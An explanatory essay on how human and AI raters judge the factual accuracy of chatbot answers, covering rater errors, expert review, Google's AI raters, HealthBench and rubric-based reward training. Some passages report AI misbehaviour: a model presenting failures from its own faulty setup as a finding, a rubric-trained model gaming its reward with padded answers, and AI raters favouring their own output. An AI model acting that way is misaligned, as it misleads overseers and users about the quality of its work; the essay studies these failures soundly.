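The benefit of combining raters depends on whether they make different mistakes or the same ones. Suppose that five raters judge each claim as true or false, independently of one another, and that each has a probability p of being right. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 0.7 for every claim, P is 0.84. With enough raters, the majority would almost always be right.

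Now suppose four-fifths of the claims are ordinary and the rest are misleading, and each rater judges 85% of the ordinary claims correctly but only 10% of the misleading ones. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, since 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.70. But the majority of five is now right on 97% of the ordinary claims and 1% of the misleading ones, or 78% overall.

| Number of raters | All claims equally hard | One-fifth of claims misleading |
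|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 75.7% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.0% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 79.6% |
| No limit | 100% | 80.0% |

Adding raters can't raise the result above 80%, because the majority will still be wrong about the misleading claims. The raters' average accuracy is 70% in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell which case applies.

Agreement among the raters is also an unreliable sign that a verdict is right. All five will agree on the wrong verdict for 59% of the misleading claims, but on the right verdict for only 44% of the ordinary ones. About a quarter of their unanimous verdicts will be wrong, compared with less than 2% if every claim were equally hard. A developer who sends only disputed claims to an expert would therefore miss most of the claims that need one.

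### Letting raters skip and sending questions to experts

The simplest remedy is to let raters say that they don't know, an option Google withdrew from Gemini's raters for most specialist questions. This helps only when raters realise that they don't know. When Denecke and Gabarron showed people the inaccurate reply about chest pain, 31% neither agreed nor disagreed that it was accurate, and might have skipped it if they could. Another 27% thought it was accurate, so they would have had no reason to skip it. Someone else has to rate the skipped questions, or the training data will include too few of the hardest ones.

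A developer can send each question to someone who knows the subject instead of relying on raters to recognise their own limits. But a person or program must first identify the subject. The ibuprofen question looks like a simple question about a sore back, and only the two other medicines make it one for a pharmacist.

A rater's expertise may have to match the question quite closely. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) recruited five annotators with advanced degrees, four of them in computer science, to judge AI-written reports on computer science questions. How deep an annotator's expertise was in the particular question affected their assessment. Even among these annotators, agreement on which reports were better was only 55%, and ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes.

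Experts are also biased. Physicians in a study by Shekar and colleagues rated an AI model's answers as significantly less accurate than doctors' answers when they were told the source. A separate group of physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference. Developers should therefore hide the source from experts as well as from other raters. Experts also sometimes disagree with each other. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts used the same criteria, scale and questions as crowdworkers but still disagreed at times, and the researchers decided against treating the experts' ratings as the truth. That study was about empathy, but in Xu and colleagues' study, experts who shared a field also reached only moderate agreement in most subjects, with kappas from 0.40 to 0.65.

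HumanSignal's *Why some training data needs subject-matter experts, not annotators* recommends that trained annotators do the routine work and experts review a selection, because experts are slow and expensive. HumanSignal sells expert annotation, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but this division of labour is sensible if the selection includes some answers that every annotator approved. HumanSignal also recommends recording who made each judgement. Only 6 of the 24 papers on human preference data that it analysed had done so. Without that record, a developer who later discovers a bad batch of medical ratings can't tell which came from people who knew any medicine.

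### Search tools, test items and confidence

A search tool works best when the rater has a specific claim to check and can recognise a good source. Having her look up every claim, even those she doesn't doubt, would catch errors such as the one about blood thinners, but it would take far longer than the three minutes Hosking and colleagues' raters spent. It would also miss omissions. Raters could catch some omissions if the guidelines had them search for the user's question before reading the answer. A search for ibuprofen with lisinopril and a diuretic would probably bring up the kidney warning.

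Test items that an expert has already judged can reveal mistakes that raters share, though they don't improve ratings by themselves. HumanSignal suggests running a trial batch and measuring both the raters' agreement and their accuracy on these items. If raters agree with each other but not with the expert, the instructions haven't given them the knowledge the task requires. Ordinary attention checks can't reveal this problem. Hosking and colleagues' raters passed nearly all of theirs and still missed most of the errors.

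A useful test set has to include items with plausible errors and items with missing warnings. If an expert tests the raters in the example above only on ordinary claims, the raters will score 85%, and the developer will never learn how they do on the misleading fifth. The set should also have enough items in each subject to show when a rater is good at history but poor at pharmacology.

Developers could also give more weight to ratings that raters feel sure about. UK AISI lists this among its open questions, along with pooling several raters' judgements, letting them discuss a case and giving them more time to reflect. Weighting by confidence works only if people are more confident when they are right. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), the difference was small. On a scale from 1 to 5, experts' average confidence was 3.58 when they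 were right and 3.46 when they were wrong, while junior researchers' averages were 3.58 and 3.40. If a developer weighted each rating by its confidence score, an expert's correct rating would count, on average, only about 3% more than a wrong one.

Those people were judging scientific taste, and confidence may be a better guide on questions of fact. But weighting by confidence could make the ratings worse where an error sounds right, because raters who have never heard of a danger may be quite sure that an answer is safe. It would be safer to weight raters by their past results on expert-checked items in the same subject.

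### Telling raters what to look for

Experts can also help by writing more specific instructions. Martin-Boyle and colleagues worked with scientists to list 20 kinds of error in AI answers about research papers, such as invented citations and failures to combine several papers correctly. The list seemed to help ten other scientists notice problems they had overlooked, especially subtle inventions and faulty citations. But these scientists were experts judging answers about their own papers, so a non-expert might learn from the list what errors to look for and still not recognise them.

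*DEER* (2025), a test of AI-written expert reports, argues that evaluators without specialist knowledge can miss errors and omissions even with a detailed rubric. It therefore adds expert guidance for each task, giving the background needed to judge that report. For the ibuprofen question, a pharmacist could write one sentence telling raters to fail any answer that doesn't warn about the kidneys.

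An experiment in *RubricBench* (2026) suggests that good criteria can greatly improve raters' judgements. Two annotators with experience of evaluating language models, but not chosen as specialists in the subjects, compared pairs of answers for 100 prompts. They picked the right answer 92% of the time with rubrics written by people, and 61% of the time with rubrics written by an AI model. This is a strong argument for having experts write criteria, which any number of raters can then use to judge any number of answers to the same question. But two people are too few to show how well ordinary raters would do, and the experiment didn't measure judgements of factual accuracy separately from judgements of other qualities.

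## When an AI model does the rating

Experts are too scarce and too slow to check every answer, so developers increasingly have a language model do the rating. They can put the written guidelines in the model's instructions, but then its ratings depend on what somebody managed to write down. They can instead train the model on items that people have already rated, without showing it the guidelines. A model trained this way can learn judgement that nobody has written down, but it also learns the human raters' mistakes.

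### Written rules or human labels

Suppose pharmacists label thousands of chatbot answers about medicines and fail those that leave out a serious interaction. A model trained on these labels may learn to fail the ibuprofen answer even if no pharmacist stated the rule. If the labels came from people who had never heard of the danger to the kidneys, the same training would teach the model that the omission doesn't matter.

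A model given the rule to fail answers that omit important safety information might do better than those people, because its general training included a good deal of pharmacology. Its success would then be weak evidence of the rule's quality, because the model, like Kimble's readers, would be filling the gaps in its instructions with what it already knew.

An AI rater that follows written rules is easier to change than one trained on labels. A developer who wants the rater to treat missing warnings more strictly can add a sentence to the guidelines, whereas changing a rater trained on labels usually requires new labels.

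*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) gives an idea of how much labels can add. In the study, 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that AI models had derived from the scientists' own papers, judging how new and feasible each idea was, how likely it was to be true, and whether they would take it up. AI models that were only prompted to rate the ideas agreed weakly with the scientists, and giving them retrieved documents or telling them to answer as a scientist helped very little. A fairly small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models.

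The scientists also favoured ideas that resembled their own, and a model trained on their ratings would presumably learn that bias along with their insight. The result shows that labels can convey scientists' taste, but it doesn't show that the verdicts were right, because nobody had tested the ideas yet.

### How Google trains its AI raters

*AIRS*, a paper by Jagnik, Yang and colleagues for the 2026 MLSys conference on machine-learning systems, describes the AI Rater Service, which Google uses to run label-trained raters on a very large scale. Ratings help Google's engineers decide whether to launch a change to Search, but human ratings are expensive and take days to arrive. Google began building raters from language models in 2023 and now has hundreds, most of which use models that are small by current standards.

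To make its Page Quality rater, Google started with scores from human raters and added information about each page from its search index. It then fine-tuned a general model, such as Gemini, on these records to produce a lighter model that predicts scores. For each search result, the rater receives:

- the search query and the user's language and country
- the page's address and domain
- the text shown on the results page
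- the main text of the page itself, without adverts and menus

Google adds grammatical annotations and, for some kinds of result, extra details such as descriptions of videos. The software joins all this into one string, with a short marker before each part. The string contains no instructions, because a fine-tuned model doesn't need a prompt template. The AI rater therefore isn't given the manual of more than 180 pages that human raters have to master. The manual influences its ratings only through its training data, which consists of scores from people who had studied the manual.

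Scores run from −1 (very bad) to 3 (very good). Google first trained the model to minimise the squared difference between its scores and the human ones. Models trained only this way predicted badly at the ends of the scale, perhaps because a guess near the middle is never far from the human score. Google therefore also rewards the model for matching human scores at the ends. The low end matters for factual accuracy because Google's human raters are supposed to give harmfully misleading pages the lowest rating.

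A few hundred large experiments use the Page Quality rater each day. Each experiment can involve up to a few hundred thousand queries, with dozens of results per query, so the rater receives over 100 million requests a day. To save computing power, the service reuses earlier ratings where it can. These can be up to 90 days old, according to Jagnik and colleagues' conference slides. Reuse covered about 40% of requests for one heavily used rater. A health page could therefore keep a good rating for some weeks after official advice changed, unless Google noticed the change and discarded the old rating.

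Google still has people check its AI raters in two ways. In continuous monitoring, people and the AI rater both score results for a fixed set of queries over a long period. If their scores diverge on some type of query, engineers look for a cause, such as a missing input. A fixed set makes the comparison fair over time, but it misses problems with new kinds of query, which are very common in search. Google therefore also uses the distribution of AI ratings to sample queries from recent experiments, and sends these to human experts, whose verdicts serve as gold labels.

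### Why the AI rater trails the best human raters

Jagnik and colleagues write that the Page Quality rater "performs on par with an average pool of human raters" but has not matched Google's most skilled experts. They give no figures with this statement. The best raters may have tacit skill that a model cannot learn from labels, though there are simpler explanations for the gap.

Google normally averages the scores of several raters. Averaging cancels out individual slips, so a model trained on the averages can be more accurate than a typical rater, just as Goldberg's formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. But errors that most raters share remain in the average. If one excellent rater spots a fault that her colleagues miss, the average will mostly reflect their mistake, and training will penalise the model for matching her score.

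The best raters may also have more information than the model. Google tells human raters to find out what other people think of a website and to check its authors' expertise. Jagnik and colleagues list the page and its address among the model's inputs, but no outside opinions of the site. A person who finds news reports of fraud can therefore give a low rating to a shop that the model rates as respectable, and she could easily write that evidence down.

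The model's small size may also contribute. To separate these explanations, Google could train the same model on its best raters' scores and give it the results of their searches. If the gap disappeared, it would have been caused by poorer labels or a lack of information. If the gap remained, the cause might be tacit skill or the model's small size.

The experts in this comparison are presumably the people best at applying Google's manual, not doctors or lawyers, so we can learn little about specialist knowledge from the gap. Matching the average rater is also a modest achievement in judging accuracy, since Google's raters often infer a page's accuracy from who wrote it.

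### Checking claims with a search engine

An AI rater that judges single claims can look them up. Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced an early method for this, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. A language model splits an answer into claims, sends queries about each one to Google Search, and decides whether the results support it.

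SAFE agreed with the crowdworkers on 72% of the roughly 16,000 claims they had checked in the FActScore biographies. The researchers then checked 100 of the disagreements themselves, with full access to the internet. They judged SAFE right in 76 cases and the crowdworkers right in 19. If those 100 cases were typical, SAFE was about 16 percentage points more accurate than the crowdworkers (28% × (0.76 − 0.19)).

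This was strong evidence that an AI rater could outdo non-experts, but the comparison was a little unfair to the crowdworkers. They had checked claims against Wikipedia, so they could be marked wrong for rejecting a true claim that Wikipedia didn't mention. The test also didn't show how accurate SAFE was overall, because the researchers checked only claims on which SAFE and the crowdworkers disagreed. On the other 72% of claims, both may sometimes have made the same mistake.

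Findeis and colleagues later adapted SAFE to compare two answers. In their system, a model decides whether a fact-checking tool would help. If so, it checks the claims in both answers and uses the results to choose between them. They tested the system on the pairs of long answers in which they had planted errors. With a simple prompt asking which answer was better, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the answer without planted errors 63% of the time. Adding the tool raised this to 81%, compared with 76.8% for the non-experts when they didn't call a tie.

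With a more detailed prompt that had it write its own answer before comparing the two, GPT-4o scored 78% without the tool and 80% with it. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require looking anything up. GPT-4o's training had probably already given it enough information to recognise many of the planted errors, but the simple prompt didn't lead it to use that information. Searching should help more when the facts are obscure or recent.

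The tool doesn't solve the problem of judging sources, because the model interprets the search results with no separate check on whether the websites are reliable. Like other claim-level methods, the tool would also miss the omission in the ibuprofen answer.

### Applying experts' guidelines

Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, tested six models as raters on specialist work in finance, law and biomedicine. They chose five datasets for which experts had agreed on the labels and the complete guidelines were available. They gave the models the guidelines and tested them on 200 items sampled from each dataset.

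With direct instructions, the four models that didn't use extended reasoning matched the experts' labels on 64% to 69% of items on average. Results varied widely between tasks; Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, scored 86.5% on one legal dataset and 47% on the other. Asking the four models to reason step by step lowered all their average scores. The two reasoning models were usually not significantly better.

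The researchers also had three models compare their labels and reasons for up to two rounds, much as human annotators might. The models' accuracy rose, and by the end they agreed almost perfectly. But they still mislabelled some items that at least one of them had labelled correctly at the start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its labels, even when they were wrong, while the others changed theirs more readily, but not always to the correct label.

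These models are now old, and newer ones would probably score higher. The study also doesn't show why the models fell short. The guidelines may have left out something the experts knew, or the models may have failed to apply adequate guidelines. A new group of experts given only the same written guidelines would have been a useful comparison, but the study did not include one.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, last updated in October 2026, includes that kind of comparison, though for political texts. Thirteen models and three PhD students in political science applied the same written codebooks to 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. The students, who were also the researchers, had no practice on the tasks and didn't discuss difficult cases. They had much the same information as the models, but they were not trained expert coders. Groups of crowdworkers, 165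 people in all, applied the codebooks to a smaller selection.

The researchers measured agreement by Krippendorff's alpha and divided the studies into two groups, according to how well the students agreed with each other:

| Studies | Students with each other | Models with students |
|---|---|---|
| Higher agreement | 0.61 | 0.47–0.64 |
| Lower agreement | 0.28 | 0.29–0.44 |

The ranges leave out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse. The others agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other, and better than the crowdworkers did. Models also disagreed with people more often on texts that people disagreed about. In the higher-agreement studies, a model matched one student's label on about 89% of texts when the other two students agreed, but on only 66% when they didn't.

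The researchers then rewrote the codebook for one of the studies where agreement was low. They clarified the definitions, stated what to include and exclude, and explained how to treat mixed cases. Agreement between the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. This probably overstates the effect of the new wording, because the three students had written it and had seen the texts before. The models hadn't taken part in that work, so their improvement is better evidence that the new wording helped. Several reached agreement of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students.

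Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer codebook. Detailed rules help only if the rater can follow them, so developers who rewrite guidelines should retest them on the model that will do the rating.

None of these tasks required checking whether a statement was true. The study shows that capable models can apply a clear written definition about as consistently as careful people. A rater judging accuracy also needs the right facts, which a codebook for political texts doesn't have to supply.

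### Professional standards and self-preference

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested leading models on its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first large round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get and attempted each task once, without human help.

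In Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*, a score of 100% means a model met every criterion Epoch would apply to an employee's work. The two best models averaged 65%. Epoch counts work at that level as a failure because someone would have to find and correct the mistakes. The models may also have met mainly the easier criteria.

In one of the failures, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a trial experiment on other AI models and set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. The percentage was correct, so a rater would have had to suspect the set-up to reject the conclusion.

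*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on a test of six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A developer therefore can't assume that a model with excellent benchmark scores can recognise good professional work.

An AI rater may also favour its own work, a bias that Findeis and colleagues list among those found in earlier research. Newer evidence is mixed. Jinming Yang and colleagues' study of 20 models, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own work and sometimes more so. But Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found only a slight preference for stories from the judge's own model family.

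The problem may be worse for accuracy than for stories, because the judging model can have learned the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer. If neither has learned that ibuprofen is dangerous with certain medicines, the judge will pass an answer that misses this, even without any favouritism. Hiding the author's name wouldn't help, and neither would using a judge from another company if it had learned the same mistake.

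AI raters can judge more accurately when they have evidence from outside the model. Findeis and colleagues asked AI raters to choose between a correct computer program and a faulty one written by GPT-4. Without tools, the raters chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that the raters may have favoured programs written in a style like their own. When the system could run code, one rater's score rose from 38% to 72%. Running a program gives a result that doesn't depend on the rater's taste, but most factual claims have no equally direct test.

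### Checking an AI rater against imperfect labels

Developers usually validate an AI rater by measuring how often it agrees with people. But if the AI rater is better than those people, this method counts its correct verdicts as errors wherever the people are wrong.

Suppose that human raters label each claim true or false and are right 85% of the time. One AI rater judges the claims independently and is right 95% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the human ones. A second AI rater imitates the human labels and matches 95% of them, with the mismatches occurring at random.

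| AI rater | Agreement with human labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81.5% | 95% |
| Imitator | 95% | 81.5% |

A developer who chose the rater with the higher agreement would get the one that makes more than three times as many mistakes. Such a test is especially likely to favour label-trained raters, because developers train them to reproduce the same kind of labels.

One option is to have experts settle the cases where the AI rater and people disagree, as Wei and colleagues did. Experts seem to be good at this. In Huang and colleagues' study, they were much more accurate when judging a dispute with evidence on both sides than when checking a claim from scratch. The experts shouldn't know which verdict came from the AI, in case they trust it too much or too little.

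An expert should also check some of the claims on which the AI and people agree, since mistakes they share can only be found there. If both are wrong on 2% of these claims, the expert has to check about 150 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

Experts will find some cases that have no single right label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes counting the ambiguous cases first one way and then the other. If 70 out of 100 answers are clearly accurate and another 10 are disputable, the developer would report that between 70% and 80% are accurate. The paper also suggests using disagreement between several models to find ambiguous cases cheaply. This would work less well for finding errors, because models that have all learned the same mistake won't disagree about it.

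Adjudication works only while experts know more than the AI rater, or can find out more. Google's best page raters still seem to meet that condition. If a model overtakes the available experts, developers need cases whose answers don't depend on an expert's opinion.

They can get some by waiting. Before the results of a large drug trial come out, a developer could have an AI rater judge several answers about whether the drug works, and then compare its verdicts with the outcome. The model must have finished training before the results came out, and it mustn't be able to look them up. This method is slow and covers only questions that somebody eventually settles. A cautious answer that was reasonable on the earlier evidence may turn out to be wrong, so one outcome is weak evidence of how well a rater judges.

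Planting errors is quicker. The developer starts with answers that experts have checked, changes a dose or a date in some, and counts how many changes the AI rater catches. The test also needs unaltered answers, because a rater that rejected everything would catch every planted error. Invented errors may be easier to spot than those chatbots make, so it is better to copy mistakes that experts have found in real answers.

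Most tests of this kind change something in the text, but a developer can also remove something. A pharmacist could write a good answer about ibuprofen, delete the kidney warning and give both versions to the AI rater. Every claim in the shorter version would still be true, so the only right reason to rate the full version higher would be that the warning matters.

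## Using written criteria as the reward in training

The third test of written rules is whether they work as a reward in training. An AI rater that notices a deleted kidney warning can still fail this test, because training can make a fault common if the criteria miss it in even a few ordinary answers. Developers now run this test mostly with rubrics that are each written for a single prompt.

### From one guideline to a rubric for each prompt

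Early training relied on overall judgements, such as which of two answers was better. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the move from these to lists of qualities, then to "atomic" criteria, each of which an answer either meets or doesn't. In mathematics and programming, developers could already reward a model for a result that software can check. Yes-or-no criteria let them give a similar kind of reward in medicine or law.

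Writing the criteria takes a lot of expert work. *Xpertbench* (2026) contains 1,346 professional tasks, and most of its rubrics have 15 to 40 criteria. An AI model drafted each rubric from an expert's reference answer. Experts then rewrote the draft so that every criterion covered a single point, and gave each one a weight from 1 to 10. Another expert in the same field reviewed the result.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, give a common scoring rule:

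score = (points for criteria met − penalties triggered) / maximum positive points

A rubric might have three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points and a penalty of 4. When the penalty is subtracted, an answer that meets the first and third criteria but triggers the penalty scores (5 + 2 − 4) / 10, or 3/10. Under Mahmoud and colleagues' rule, which also gives credit for each penalty avoided, the same answer would score 7/14. A blank answer would score 4/14 under their rule and 0 under the first method.

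Rao and Callison-Burch raise any negative score to 0. An answer that meets only the 2-point criterion and triggers the penalty therefore scores the same as a blank one, and further mistakes don't lower its score. They also let an AI rater reply that it can't assess a criterion. If the rater can't assess the 3-point criterion and the developer leaves it out of the total, the first answer's score rises from 3/10 to 3/7.

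### HealthBench and its physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known collection of expert-written rubrics. It tests medical answers in 5,000 conversations. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for these conversations, or nearly ten for each. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 262 physicians took part in the project.

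There are also 34 "consensus" criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly, that apply to many conversations rather than one. The data on agreement cover only these 34. 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on whether particular answers met them. Two to five physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

OpenAI reported agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the AI rater. This range probably comes from a stricter measure than percent agreement, since the physicians were unanimous on 77.5% of cases. The AI rater, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Macro F1 averages the rater's F1 on "met" and on "not met", so a rater that always chose "met" would score less than 0.44, even though the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met.

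OpenAI concluded that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a later Japanese adaptation, gave results slightly less favourable to AI raters. On 52 cases that overlapped with OpenAI's data, AI raters scored 0.667 to 0.674 for agreement with the physicians, who scored 0.728 for agreement with each other.

Two physicians also judged 911 items in the Japanese version. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.512, and their scores for whole answers differed by 0.235 on average, out of a maximum of 1. Differences that large matter little when averaged over thousands of answers, but they make the reward for any single answer very uncertain.

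Rewriting the criteria might not help much. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion physicians were applying explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether they disagreed. Disagreement was more likely when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no more likely when the medical question was uncertain. Missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation, so the causes of most of the disagreement are unknown.

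HealthBench scores also depend on the AI rater. *MeditronFO* (2026), which presents a set of medical models, rescored an OpenAI model with a different rater. At low reasoning effort, the model scored higher than OpenAI had reported for it at high effort. Yet the new rater was stricter on the consensus criteria, so no single correction would make the two sets of scores comparable.

### What training on rubrics gained

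The team behind *Rubrics as Rewards* took the next step and trained on rubrics. AI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of scientific ones, usually working from a reference answer. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini scored them against the rubric. The training method, called GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group:

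advantage = (answer's score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If all 16 answers leave out the kidney warning, they all get the same score on the criterion about it, so that criterion has no effect.

The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than a model trained on simple ratings from 1 to 10, and up to 7% higher on a difficult set of multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, not percentage points. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "contains correct information", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because it missed what a particular question required.

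In a separate experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on another 1,000:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

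An AI model given a good answer could evidently turn it into criteria about as useful as the physicians' own. Experts may therefore contribute more by knowing what a good answer contains than by phrasing the criteria.

The gains on HealthBench may be overstated, because GPT-4o-mini scored the answers in both training and testing. A model that learned to exploit that rater's mistakes would also do well on the test. The multiple-choice gain is smaller but doesn't have this problem.

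The AI-written criteria for errors did not improve the HealthBench score, which stayed at 37.2% without them. The researchers suggest that anticipating a model's worst mistakes takes human expertise. Some of the other criteria are poor too. One science prompt asks how "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers, affect solubility. The rubric repeats the word and gives 4 of its 24 positive points for explaining it, but only 5 for the correct conclusion.

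### Rewarding a model for true claims

Developers can also build the reward from claim-level ratings, which saves writing a rubric for each prompt. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* uses this formula for answers in the required format:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that search results support. W is 1 if an AI rater prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ weight the second and third terms. The first term is almost the same as factual precision, which favours short answers, so the second term rewards detail. The third discourages answers that list true facts without addressing the question.

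The formula still rewards some guessing. If an answer has eight supported claims out of ten, then under the first term alone, adding another claim raises the expected reward when that claim has more than a 73% chance of being supported. The detail term, with λ set to 0.1, lowers this threshold to 65%, so a model could raise its expected reward by adding a claim that has a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

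The first two terms, like F1@K, treat all supported claims the same. Only the third term could reward the kidney warning for its importance, and the AI rater would have to recognise that importance.

*Only Say What You Know* compares a claim-based reward of this kind with one that penalises any inconsistency with retrieved evidence, however many claims are right. The stricter reward does less to encourage answers that include an error among many correct facts, but it strongly encourages short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims has a 77% chance of containing no errors, and one with twenty has a 36% chance.

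Checking claims against search results throughout training also takes a lot of resources. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by preparing a checklist from facts the original model could already state correctly. However, such a checklist can't include a danger the model had never learned about.

### Why a good rule can fail in training

A weighted sum lets an answer make up for a serious omission with minor points. For example, a rubric for the ibuprofen question might give 5 points for the kidney warning and 1 point each for ten routine facts, such as taking the tablets with food. An answer with every routine fact but no warning would score 10/15, while a short answer with only the warning would score 5/15.

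*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics with a sum of this kind as the reward. The model's score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, including one against burying the referral in text.

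The researchers could see the incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescoring them. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, less than the change from a harmless paraphrase.

Cutting the answers by 42% barely improved them, so length alone didn't explain the damage. Grouping the same criteria, and giving an answer credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss. Mahmoud and colleagues blamed missing criteria for a similar failure. That could also be part of the cause here, since regrouping left most of the loss unexplained.

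AI raters scored these answers instead of doctors, but two raters from different companies also preferred the untrained model's medical answers when they saw no rubric. Both preferred the trained model for creative writing and general conversation, and they disagreed about science. Adding up scores on separate criteria may do more harm in medicine because one decision can matter more than everything else in the answer.

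Another weakness is that the AI rater makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues examined cases where GPT-4o-mini, the rater used in training, judged that a model had just learned to satisfy a criterion. On medical questions, three stronger AI raters unanimously rejected 39% of these judgements early in training and 65% later. When training used a stronger rater, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

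GPT-4o-mini made three kinds of mistakes, in similar numbers. It gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, credited things the answer only implied, or accepted the right topic in place of the right claim. As an example of the third kind, an answer that told the patient to "be careful with your kidneys" might pass a criterion about the three-drug combination. The number of mistakes grew during training, but the mix hardly changed.

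Errors in the reward do the most harm if they are concentrated among the highest-scoring answers. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the known solution to the standard training formula. Ideal training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the penalty for moving away from the original model, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A small difference in reward can therefore become a large difference in how often the model gives an answer.

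For example, suppose 2% of a model's answers contain a dangerous error that the rubric misses, and these answers all get the top score of 1. The other answers' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If β is 0.1, ideal training raises the share of dangerous answers from 2% to 17%. If β is 0.05, it raises the share to 29%. If the dangerous answers' scores had also been spread evenly from 0 to 1, their share would have stayed at 2%.

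A developer who checked the rubric on a random sample of ordinary answers would find this error in only one out of fifty, whether or not it was concentrated among the top answers. Conversely, Zhang and colleagues calculated that a reward that ranked only the best tenth of answers correctly and misjudged the rest came close to the ideal result, once training had moved the model moderately far from where it started.

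### When the criteria don't settle the winner

A weighted sum at least fixes how much each criterion counts. Many rubrics list criteria but include no rule for when they conflict. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) compare two answers to a question about how to get to a campus. The first meets two criteria by naming two ways to travel and mentioning the cost. The second meets two others by recommending a single option and using at most 12 words. The first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if its criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, and loses by the same margin if the weights are swapped. A rubric that allows both sets of weights therefore doesn't settle which answer is better.

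The researchers gave six AI models the results of such comparisons on five criteria. They told the models to name a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and not to go by the majority of criteria. All six models judged every clear case correctly, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted. Whenever a model chose the same answer after the two answers swapped places, that answer had won on more criteria.

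Models that reasoned before answering almost never broke the rule, but reasoning can't determine a trade-off that the rubric doesn't specify. When the rubric had no rule for conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol, a leading model, picked a winner in 44% of the 400 conflicts it judged. In two-thirds of those verdicts, it didn't mention the assumption it had made.

Much of experts' unstated judgement consists of weighing one quality against another. Stiennon and colleagues' raters had to learn this through practice. If the rubric doesn't include how to weigh the qualities, an AI rater still produces a verdict, using a trade-off that no expert chose. In the ibuprofen example, a rater that chose the answer that was better on most qualities would favour one that is shorter, friendlier and clearer about the dose over one whose only advantage is the kidney warning. Training on such verdicts would teach the model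 the same priorities.

Dawes found that exact weights matter little for average accuracy over many predictions, but in these conflicts the weights decide the result. Leaving the trade-off to an AI rater isn't always worse than setting explicit weights. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the most successful version had the rater read all the criteria and give one overall score, though nobody can inspect how it weighed them.

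Inferring the trade-off between criteria from people's past choices is possible but unreliable. Pan and colleagues used up to four choices per person to narrow down the weight that person gave each criterion. This let them predict the preferred answer in more comparisons, but 15.1% of these added predictions contradicted the person's actual choice, compared with 0.7% where one answer was at least as good on every criterion.

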